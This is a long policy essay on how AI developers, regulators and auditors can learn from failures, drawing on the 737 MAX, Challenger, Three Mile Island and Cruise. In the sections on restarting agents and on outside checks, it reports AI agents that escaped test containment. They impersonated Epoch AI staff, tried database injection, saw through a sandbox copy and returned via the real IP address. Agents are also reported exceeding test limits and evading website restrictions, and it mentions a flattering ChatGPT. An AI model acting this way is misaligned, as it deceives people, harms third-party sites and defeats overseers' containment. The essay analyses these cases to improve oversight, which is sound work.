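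OpenAI took similar steps after ChatGPT became too flattering. It restored the old version, traced the fault to a training signal and promised to let behavioural concerns block a launch. The quick repair is useful because it gives the company time to make the slower ones, as long as it goes on to make them.

Repairs also differ in strength. *RCA²*, guidance that the US National Patient Safety Foundation published for hospitals in 2015, ranks them by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. It rates training courses and new written policies as weak, and equipment that makes the error physically impossible as strong. Removing an AI agent's network access is similarly strong, whereas adding a sentence to its instructions is more like putting up a warning sign. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both clear instructions and a strict list of permitted network addresses, but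 a developer in a hurry may change only the instructions because that takes a minute.

### Making corrective actions stick

A corrective action is a specific change made because of an investigation, with an owner, a deadline and a check that it works. "Strengthen oversight of agents" doesn't qualify, because nobody could tell whether it had happened. The water company whose agent closed the wrong valve might write these instead:

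| Finding | Change | Owner | Deadline | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a map made before a pipe was moved | Load the current map, and make the software refuse valve commands based on an old one | Head of network data | 2 days | Give the agent an old map in a sealed copy of the system |
| One employee approved 60 requests in a night, a few seconds each | Restore the second approval and limit requests per shift | Operations director | 2 weeks | After three months, plant wrong requests and count how many staff reject |
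| A manager could drop a safeguard to save money | Have someone outside that budget review any such change | Chief executive | 3 months | After a year, an auditor looks for safeguards that disappeared without review |

Whoever owns a fix needs the authority and money to make it. If the operations director can't hire a second approver for nights, the fix should belong to someone who can. Someone other than the owner should check the fix by testing what happens at two in the morning instead of reading the new procedure. The company should also publish which fixes are unfinished. The NTSB does something similar by keeping a public list of its recommendations and marking inadequate responses "unacceptable".

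A quiet period after a repair is sometimes good evidence that it worked. If a developer's agents used to get hold of forbidden passwords 12 times a year, at random, and the repair did nothing, the chance of three months without a case would be

e^(−12 × 0.25) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

If a failure used to happen once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that it won't recur in the three months after a repair, even if the repair is useless. Waiting three months is therefore almost no help in judging whether the repair worked, so the company has to try to provoke the failure in a test.

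Such a test should cover more than the original accident. *v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, a forum post, borrows a method from self-driving cars, where engineers divide the possible situations into "buckets" by features such as manoeuvre, surrounding traffic and weather. For an AI model, the dimensions might be what someone requested, who requested it and how the model should respond. Developers already find failures, retrain and test again. The post adds an explicit map of the buckets, so that a newly discovered failure can add a dimension to every later test. After Irregular's accident, for example, a developer might add whether the target's name exists in the real world, which would turn a map of 60 buckets into one of 120. That requires much more testing, but a developer that retested only the original case might train the model to pass just that case.

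### When agents may run again

Practice 7 of the October 2026 US guidance, the only practice in its recovery stage, calls for developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. Strengthening is important because an agent has already gotten past the old containment.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident at Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. The firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes AI benchmarks, though the answers didn't exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to insert commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's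 IP address and went back twice.

The redirect changed where the agents started but evidently left the route to the real site open. An engineer could have found this in a few minutes by trying to reach the numerical address from inside the test environment. The redirect also left the agents with an impossible task and an instruction not to stop.

The rest of the US guidance suggests what a fuller verification would include. Engineers would look for anything the agents had left behind, and for ways the agents could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. People and AI systems would then attack the repaired controls, but the AI systems would do so only where their stray actions could not harm critical systems. It would be sensible to restart one agent on a short task, with a person watching, before restarting a thousand. If the developer replaces the model between the verification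 and the restart, it should repeat the verification.

The developer should write the restart conditions before anyone knows how long it will take to meet them. A team that has already lost three weeks will find it easy to dismiss the last condition as a formality.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The night before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out much of what happened, so mechanics missed the warning.

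Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off that motor. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which was due to be finished around April. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they apparently switched the motor back on.

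The second crash happened even though investigators had understood the role of MCAS within weeks of the first. The FAA and Boeing had relied on pilots to handle the fault until MCAS was fixed, without testing whether they could. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds, but the NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. An AI developer makes the same kind of assumption if it responds to an incident by telling staff to watch an agent more carefully until engineers fix the cause.

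China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the FAA followed two days later. Regulators around the world stopped 387 aircraft. Boeing could not decide when they would fly again, and neither could the FAA alone. In April, the European regulator told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself and conduct its own wider review. It also required that both accidents be sufficiently understood and that pilots be adequately trained.

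The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to separate some wiring and show that MCAS now compared two sensors, acted only once each time they detected a problem, and never pushed the nose down more than a pilot could counter by pulling back on the control column. American, Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators tried the new procedures with airline crews of varying experience. Airlines had to train pilots in simulators and fly each parked aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flying it in January 2023.

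The long review found problems that a quick one would have missed. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator discovered that a different computer fault could also push the nose down, and Boeing redesigned the system so that two flight computers checked each other. Regulators also examined the certification process, in which Boeing employees had done much of the work on the FAA's behalf, and Congress tightened the rules for this in December 2020. But the conditions for the restart did not cover errors in Boeing's factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers there had left out four bolts.

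An AI developer faced with a 20-month grounding would probably abandon the model and train another. A regulator should therefore attach the conditions for restarting to the failure instead of the model, so that a successor, or the same model under a new name, has to pass the same tests.

### How NASA lost the lessons of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened a rubber seal in a booster joint, and hot gas had burned through. NASA had seen damaged seals since 1981 and kept flying. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against it. The presidential commission's recommendations included redesigning the joint and creating a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at its headquarters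 and resumed flights in September 1988.

No shuttle was lost to a booster seal again. But on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off in more than 80% of the launches for which investigators had usable pictures. In October 2002 a piece had hit a booster. Managers told engineers to find the cause, but they set the deadline after the next launch and did not make that launch depend on the answer. The engineers had still not finished when Columbia took off in January.

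The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had a safety office, but its staff still depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to challenge. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how NASA came to accept the damaged seals, and introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which anyone at NASA could have read. NASA had redesigned the seal and used the new design on every mission, but it had mostly not put the lesson about safety staff into practice.

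The Columbia board named 15 recommendations that NASA had to meet before flying again. An outside panel judged that NASA had not fully met three of them, but NASA launched Discovery in July 2005 anyway. The tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. NASA could see that the repair had failed because it had fitted new cameras to watch for foam loss, and it halted flights for another year.

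### Do organisations learn from their failures?

Two disasters at one agency are not enough to show how organisations usually behave. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied the accidents and incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 in *Learning from Complexity*. They counted an airline as learning if its accident and incident rate fell, after adjusting for other influences. Airlines whose past errors had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose errors were similar. The researchers' explanation is that similar errors encourage simple explanations, such as blaming the pilot, whereas varied errors force people to search more widely. The benefit appeared mainly among specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

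Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, applied a similar approach to rockets. They used the record of orbital launches since the start of the space age to estimate how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, especially from large failures, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. This supports Leveson's view, at least for rockets, that organisations learn little from success.

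Neither study was an experiment. After losing a satellite, a launch organisation may also get a new director and a bigger budget, whose effects are hard to separate from those of learning. Organisations that close after a disaster drop out of the data, so the survivors may make the whole group look better at learning than it was.

The larger difficulty in applying these results to AI is that models change quickly. An airline flies the same type of aircraft for decades, so what it learns about a valve stays useful for that long. If a share s of a developer's lessons still applies after each change of model, the share left after n changes is s^n. With three changes a year and s = 0.9, 73% of the lessons still apply after one year and 39% after three. With s = 0.6, only 22% still apply after one year.

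The value of s is lower for patches against one model's tricks than for rules about who may stop a run. Compared with repairing a particular fault, repairing a process is therefore probably worth more in AI than in aviation. The airline result also suggests that a developer should study a variety of near misses. It is unclear whether a company with one main model and many uses for it is more like a specialist airline or a generalist one.

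The finding that large failures teach more is unwelcome for AI, since nobody should want large failures. Failures are also often less clear in AI than they were for the rocket organisations, because everyone agrees that a launch failed when the rocket explodes.

### Sharing lessons with rivals

The generalist airlines learned from other companies' accidents. AI developers can do the same only if they hear about one another's accidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the private agreement under which developers already exchange some safety information. According to its slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop, the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments. It also warned against designing an exchange that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report.

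The warning seems right. If telling a rival about a suspected flaw started a 72-hour deadline, company lawyers would want to approve every message first. But a government should not let a company replace a report with the private exchange, because the members' agents could also harm people outside the Forum.

Trade secrets limit what companies will tell each other, even in private. An engineer who explains to a competitor which practice tasks taught an agent to break rules also reveals something about how to build such tasks. The company could instead share the test that exposed the fault. A competitor could use it to check its own model for the same fault without learning how the company trained the first one.

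Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing lessons than companies sometimes suggest. American and European law forbids rivals to fix prices or restrict output together. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical data about cyber threats, such as malware signatures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint promise by five developers to keep their agents switched off until all five had made a repair would be riskier, because it could look like an agreement to restrict output. Each developer could instead decide for itself after reading the same lesson, or a regulator could order all five to stop.

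A step-by-step account of an escape is dangerous to share, partly because the next agent might read it. The finding that one tired employee approved 60 requests a night would help an attacker much less, and it would be useful to almost any company that employs approvers. Lessons about process are therefore often the safest to publish, as well as the longest-lasting.

On 13 November 2026, Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs each published an account of the October events. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) covers three of them and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, according to Neely. That gap was a process failure that other firms can learn from.

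Epoch AI also proposed minimum standards for companies that test AI agents: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Testers can ask for consent from websites they plan to use, but consent offers little protection to a website that an agent reaches by accident, because nobody knew to ask. Protecting those websites would depend mostly on monitoring.

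No regulator had required either report. Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish, and that voluntary reports like these will set the standards that laws later copy. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers funded from 1894 to test electrical devices, decades before governments adopted such rules. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The process he describes also depends on the victim noticing the attack and identifying whose agent it was. Epoch AI has many staff who study AI, but a small charity with a broken website might never find out what happened.

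Governments can publish their own failures too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 of its test runs and found 19 cases, in 10 of the runs, where an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. Seventeen of the cases came from one model, Mythos 5, mostly from a single line of activity by one agent over four days in July 2026. Because the institute gave the total number of runs, other testers can compare the share of runs affected, about 8%, with their own. Since most of the cases are related, they provide less evidence of how often agents misbehave than 19 independent cases would.

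### Outside checks

A company can report that it has fixed a fault when it has not, whether dishonestly or by mistake. Outside auditors can check such claims. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure them against.

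How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. They might confirm that the company had written a corrective action. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. They could read the logs and ask the night shift whether anything had changed. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

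Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Serious incidents and major releases would trigger new reviews. If audits were only annual, like those of company accounts, they could certify a repair to a model that customers no longer use.

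The companies will pay the auditors, as companies do in accounting, where this can create a conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in a fraud that the audit had not stopped, and Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from a market for AI audits, but the safeguards would also constrain those organisations.

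There are few auditors to choose from. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and questions about why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. Cybersecurity firms know how to check whether an intruder has left a server, and the research organisations know how a model might hide what it is doing. Verifying a repair after an agent escapes takes both, so a company could reasonably hire one of each.

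Other outsiders need no contract. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces of AI agents on the public internet. In October 2026 its volunteers reported that agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs, but did not establish that any attempt succeeded. MiniMax and GLM come from Chinese developers, which the American commitments do not cover. In another case the volunteers could not identify the model or its operator. They see only what reaches the public internet, but no company can withdraw their access or choose their questions. An auditor inside a company could check each sighting of its models against its incident log. A sighting with no matching entry would mean that the company's monitoring had missed the incident or that someone had left it out of the log.

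## Keeping firms, regulators and knowledge intact after a failure

An auditor can check a repair only while someone still has the logs and can explain them. After a serious failure, the logs, the people who understand them and even the regulator can disappear quickly. It helps to decide beforehand what must survive, because the company often doesn't need to.

### What has to survive

Suppose a start-up sells an AI agent that dispatches ambulances, and one night the agent sends several to the wrong towns. Investigators need the agent's logs, the exact version of the model and a way to reach the engineers who built it. A regulator needs enough authority to apply the lesson to other dispatch software. The injured patients need somebody who can compensate them, and the ambulance service needs another way to send ambulances to the next call. If all these needs are met, the start-up can close with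 little loss to society.

Governments are tempted to rescue a company when many people depend on it. The usual objection is that a company which expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. This seems right, but even the threat of closure is a weak incentive when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $20 billion. Extra security for $50 million a year would halve that chance, which cuts the expected harm by

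0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million a year.

The security is worth buying, but the owners will not buy it. They can lose at most $2 billion, so the security saves them only $10 million a year, or nothing if they expect a rescue. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose and may gamble on a risky release.

A government can keep a service running without sparing its owners. When an American bank fails, the federal deposit insurer often sells the bank's accounts to another bank over a weekend, so customers can use their money on Monday even though the shareholders lose their investment. Moving the ambulance agent to a new owner would be harder, because the buyer would also need engineers who understood it.

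### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her seriously. Engineering consultants hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the taxi moved towards the edge of the road when it should have made an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

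Cruise could fix those faults, and about a month later it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. Its disclosures to regulators did more lasting damage.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. Staff planned to play a video of the whole event and answer questions. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent the complete video that day to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, but left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October, according to the agency's *Consent Order*. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits.

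Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that the robotaxi had caused the accident. They said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because the lawyers concentrated on the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. But anyone who read only the inquiry Cruise paid for would have had a milder view of the company.

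Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 payment to a California regulator. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive and many other senior people left.

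GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business on 10 December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, according to ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024). GM did not cite the crash, but months off the road had left Cruise in a worse position to compete.

Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that the robotaxi industry carried on as GM withdrew, with Waymo, Cruise's main rival, expanding into more cities. California had punished one company instead of banning robotaxis, and had tried a smaller sanction first. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state asked the company to halve its fleet. The October suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a human driver on board.

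Much of the evidence survived too. Cruise published the law firm's report and a redacted version of the technical report, and prosecutors counted this in its favour. NHTSA required Cruise to submit a plan to improve its reporting and to give updates every 90 days on its software and safety measures. These requirements were also binding on Cruise's successors.

The knowledge held by Cruise's staff was at greater risk of being lost. GM (2024) said it would combine Cruise's technical staff with its own, but in February 2025 it dismissed about half of Cruise's remaining workforce. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that GM hoped to rehire some of them for a new self-driving project.

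### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted, though little radiation reached the public. A valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake. They corrected it in time, but the crew in Pennsylvania never received the warning.

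After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the utilities that owned reactors feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes this shared risk in his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*. By the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and circulate lessons.

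INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many team members are on loan from other plants, so they know what the work looks like when nobody is inspecting it. The team watches the staff for about two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Rees describes how INPO presented the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who now knew its grade. The utilities' jointly owned insurer also required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums.

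Embarrassment did not always make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the NRC, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior management was at fault, and in early 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired early. Peer pressure seems to have worked there mainly because the NRC had already shut the plant.

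The industry's record improved. The average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, some weak plants closed, and competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. Fewer shutdowns also do not prove that a meltdown has become less likely. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

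Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. In 1984 a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on events at plants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold the reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff franker, but it also means that people who live beside a reactor can't find out its grade and have to trust an inspector whose members are the companies it inspects.

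*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the comparison are that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that it can be useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One reason INPO's approach might fail is that AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a manager could show a neighbouring utility how to run a control room without helping a competitor.

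An AI institute could avoid some of this by having its visitors watch the night shift, shutdown drills and the handling of alarms, but not training methods. It could publish its grades and keep the detailed findings private. It would still need to be backed by a regulator that could stop a developer with a bad grade.

### How institutions fail after an accident

Concealment and scapegoating often go together. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the error at once. The hospital dismissed her, settled privately with the family and did not report the error to regulators as it should have. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip the next year. Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the drug cabinet, which she said staff did routinely at the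 time because of technical problems. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Nurses around the country said the verdict would make them less willing to report mistakes.

A frightened public may also demand a ban. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. Italy kept importing electricity from France, which generates most of its power in reactors. It still had to worry about accidents in neighbouring countries, but had fewer experts of its own to judge them. A ban can be right, especially where the next failure might be unsurvivable. But a government that bans the use of a technology should still allow research and pay some people to understand what other countries are doing with it.

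The NRC responded more selectively to Three Mile Island. It kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed until 1985, had other reactors of the same make shut down for changes, and let most of the rest run.

Regulators can fail by becoming too close to the industry. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one American agency both regulated offshore drilling and collected billions of dollars in royalties from it, so strict rules could reduce that revenue. After the spill, the government broke up the agency and made a separate bureau responsible for safety. Regulation therefore continued, whereas nothing replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board when the government dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation.

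### The dismissals at OpenAI

An institution can also lose the people who understand its failures. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR.

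OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators.

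The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the reason she heard for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers said that colleagues were now afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the case to restrict outside auditors.

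Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. A company with dangerous secrets must be able to remove people who mishandle them, and disappearing messages leave investigators nothing to read. But some of the damage to learning occurs either way. OpenAI lost its technical contact with METR. Staff who don't know what the three researchers did wrong will also struggle to tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious ones may avoid them all. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and whether it had dismissed others for raising concerns.

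### Protecting people who speak up

California's frontier AI law bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act on it. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it may not cover a case like Korbak's. A developer could close that gap by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what its staff may tell the evaluator and through which channels.

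An outside arbiter could also review the dismissal of anyone who had worked on an incident in the previous year. The arbiter could see the confidential evidence and tell the remaining staff whether it supported the company's reason. Removing someone who really had leaked secrets would take longer, though the company could suspend their access at once and keep paying them until the decision. Some employees might also volunteer for an investigation just to gain the protection.

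People who leave also need protection. In 2024, current and former AI company staff wrote an open letter against agreements under which departing workers could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Newsday reported that OpenAI had by then released its former employees from such agreements after public criticism. Some departures are justified, as several at Cruise probably were. But the people most responsible for a failure often know the most about it, so a company can make part of their severance pay conditional on answering investigators' questions for a year or two.

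### Insurance and reserves

Someone has to pay the victims of an accident even if the company can't. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges this for American reactors. The owner of each site now buys $500 million of insurance. If claims exceed that, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, for a total of about $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, insurers began paying evacuees' living costs within days, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

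The shared payments give every utility a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. In return, the law limits the industry's liability to roughly the size of the pool, and victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that. Critics call the limit a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, so the pool would fall far short of covering an accident on that scale.

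The amount of insurance companies must carry also affects how careful they are. If the $2 billion developer had to insure against the full $20 billion loss, and the insurer could verify its security, the $50 million of extra protection would cut its premium by about $100 million a year, so the owners would buy it. With only $5 billion of cover, they wouldn't buy it because the saving would be about $25 million, less than the protection costs.

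Insurers can price coverage for a nuclear plant because they have decades of data and INPO's grades. They have little comparable data on AI agents, and in 2025 some American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Developers also have little reason to insure against harm if no court will hold them responsible for it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The bill includes criminal liability, which would give firms more reason to be careful but also more reason to hide incidents.

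Compensation for victims does not pay for the clean-up. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, of which the owner's property insurance covered $300 million. The owner nearly went bankrupt, and the money took years to arrange. NRC rules require reactor owners to set aside funds to dismantle their plants, and an AI developer could keep a much smaller reserve for closing down safely. Twenty engineers for a year at $500,000 each, plus $2 million for storage, would cost $12 million. The reserve should be held in a trust that the company's other creditors can't reach, although this also prevents the company from spending the money on anything else.

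### Custody of records

Records can be lost when a company fails, as happened at Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed in fraud. In August 2018, shortly before it dissolved, Theranos gave prosecutors an encrypted copy of its database of patients' test results. Staff then dismantled the original system. Nobody could open the copy because the government did not have the key, and at the founder's trial each side blamed the other for the loss.

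An AI developer could deposit its incident logs, model versions and training records with a custodian while it is still healthy. The custodian should restore a sample every few months and check that someone outside the company can read it. The deposit would be expensive to guard, since it might contain customers' private conversations and a model that thieves could misuse. One precaution is to split the encryption key between the custodian and a court. The law would also have to stop a bankruptcy trustee from deleting the records to save money or selling them to the highest bidder.

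### Sanctions and budgets fixed in advance

A regulator that can only fine a company a little or close it will often do too little, because closure seems excessive until very late. John Braithwaite and Ian Ayres proposed a ladder of increasing penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). For a developer of AI agents, it might look like this:

| What the regulator finds | Consequence | How the company gets it lifted |
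|---|---|---|
| A complete report arrives late | A fine and monthly meetings | Three months of punctual reports |
| A report omits facts the company knew | A larger fine and an outside monitor, at the company's expense | A check of all its earlier reports |
| A repair misses its deadline | The affected agents lose internet access | The repair passes an independent test |
| The same fault harms outsiders again | No new releases | An outside investigation and proof that the cause is gone |
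| Managers hide serious harm | Public service stops, and the custodian takes copies of all records | New managers and the regulator's consent |

Every step should leave the company able to test its systems under supervision, since otherwise it can't show that it has improved. Companies may decide the lower fines are worth paying, so these should rise with each repeat violation. Officials may also start classing serious findings as minor to avoid imposing the upper steps, particularly when many customers depend on the company.

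Regulators can resist pressure more easily if nobody can quickly cut their budget. The NRC recovers nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still approves its spending each year. Commissioners' fixed terms also did not stop President Trump from dismissing one of them in June 2025. Fees are riskier in an industry with few large companies, because a regulator that closes one of them loses a large part of its income. A budget approved for five years at a time would be safer, but it would also protect a bad regulator, so the law should require an outside review before each renewal.

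### Competition and investors

These protections require money or time, and companies are reluctant to spend either while rivals are close behind. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

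Good managers can face the same pressure. Suppose two developers could each release a model a month early by skipping some checks. Skipping them adds $100 million to a developer's own expected accident costs, but releasing before its rival takes $200 million in business from the rival. If the rival waits, a developer gains $100 million by skipping the checks. If the rival skips them, a developer loses $100 million by skipping them too, or $200 million by waiting. Each does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, yet if both skip them, neither gets ahead and each is $100 million worse off than if both had waited.

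Hatz reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In this model, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner. A developer that buys a better off switch might therefore use it to justify shorter tests. A regulator could watch for this by comparing how long each new AI system spends in testing.

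Jackson's argument that resilience pays off in the long run should appeal to a pension fund that plans to hold its shares for decades. It will mean less to an investor who hopes to sell next spring, or to a start-up that will run out of money before then.

A rule that applies to every developer removes the reward for going first. After a serious incident, a regulator could briefly stop all agents that might share the fault, as the NRC did with reactors of the same make as Three Mile Island's. The company that reported the incident would then not fall behind its rivals. But the rivals would have to stop their agents because of its report, so they might press it to keep quiet, and a company that was already behind might exaggerate a fault to stop everyone else. The regulator would need engineers who could check within days which systems shared the fault, so that the others could restart.

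## A worked case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

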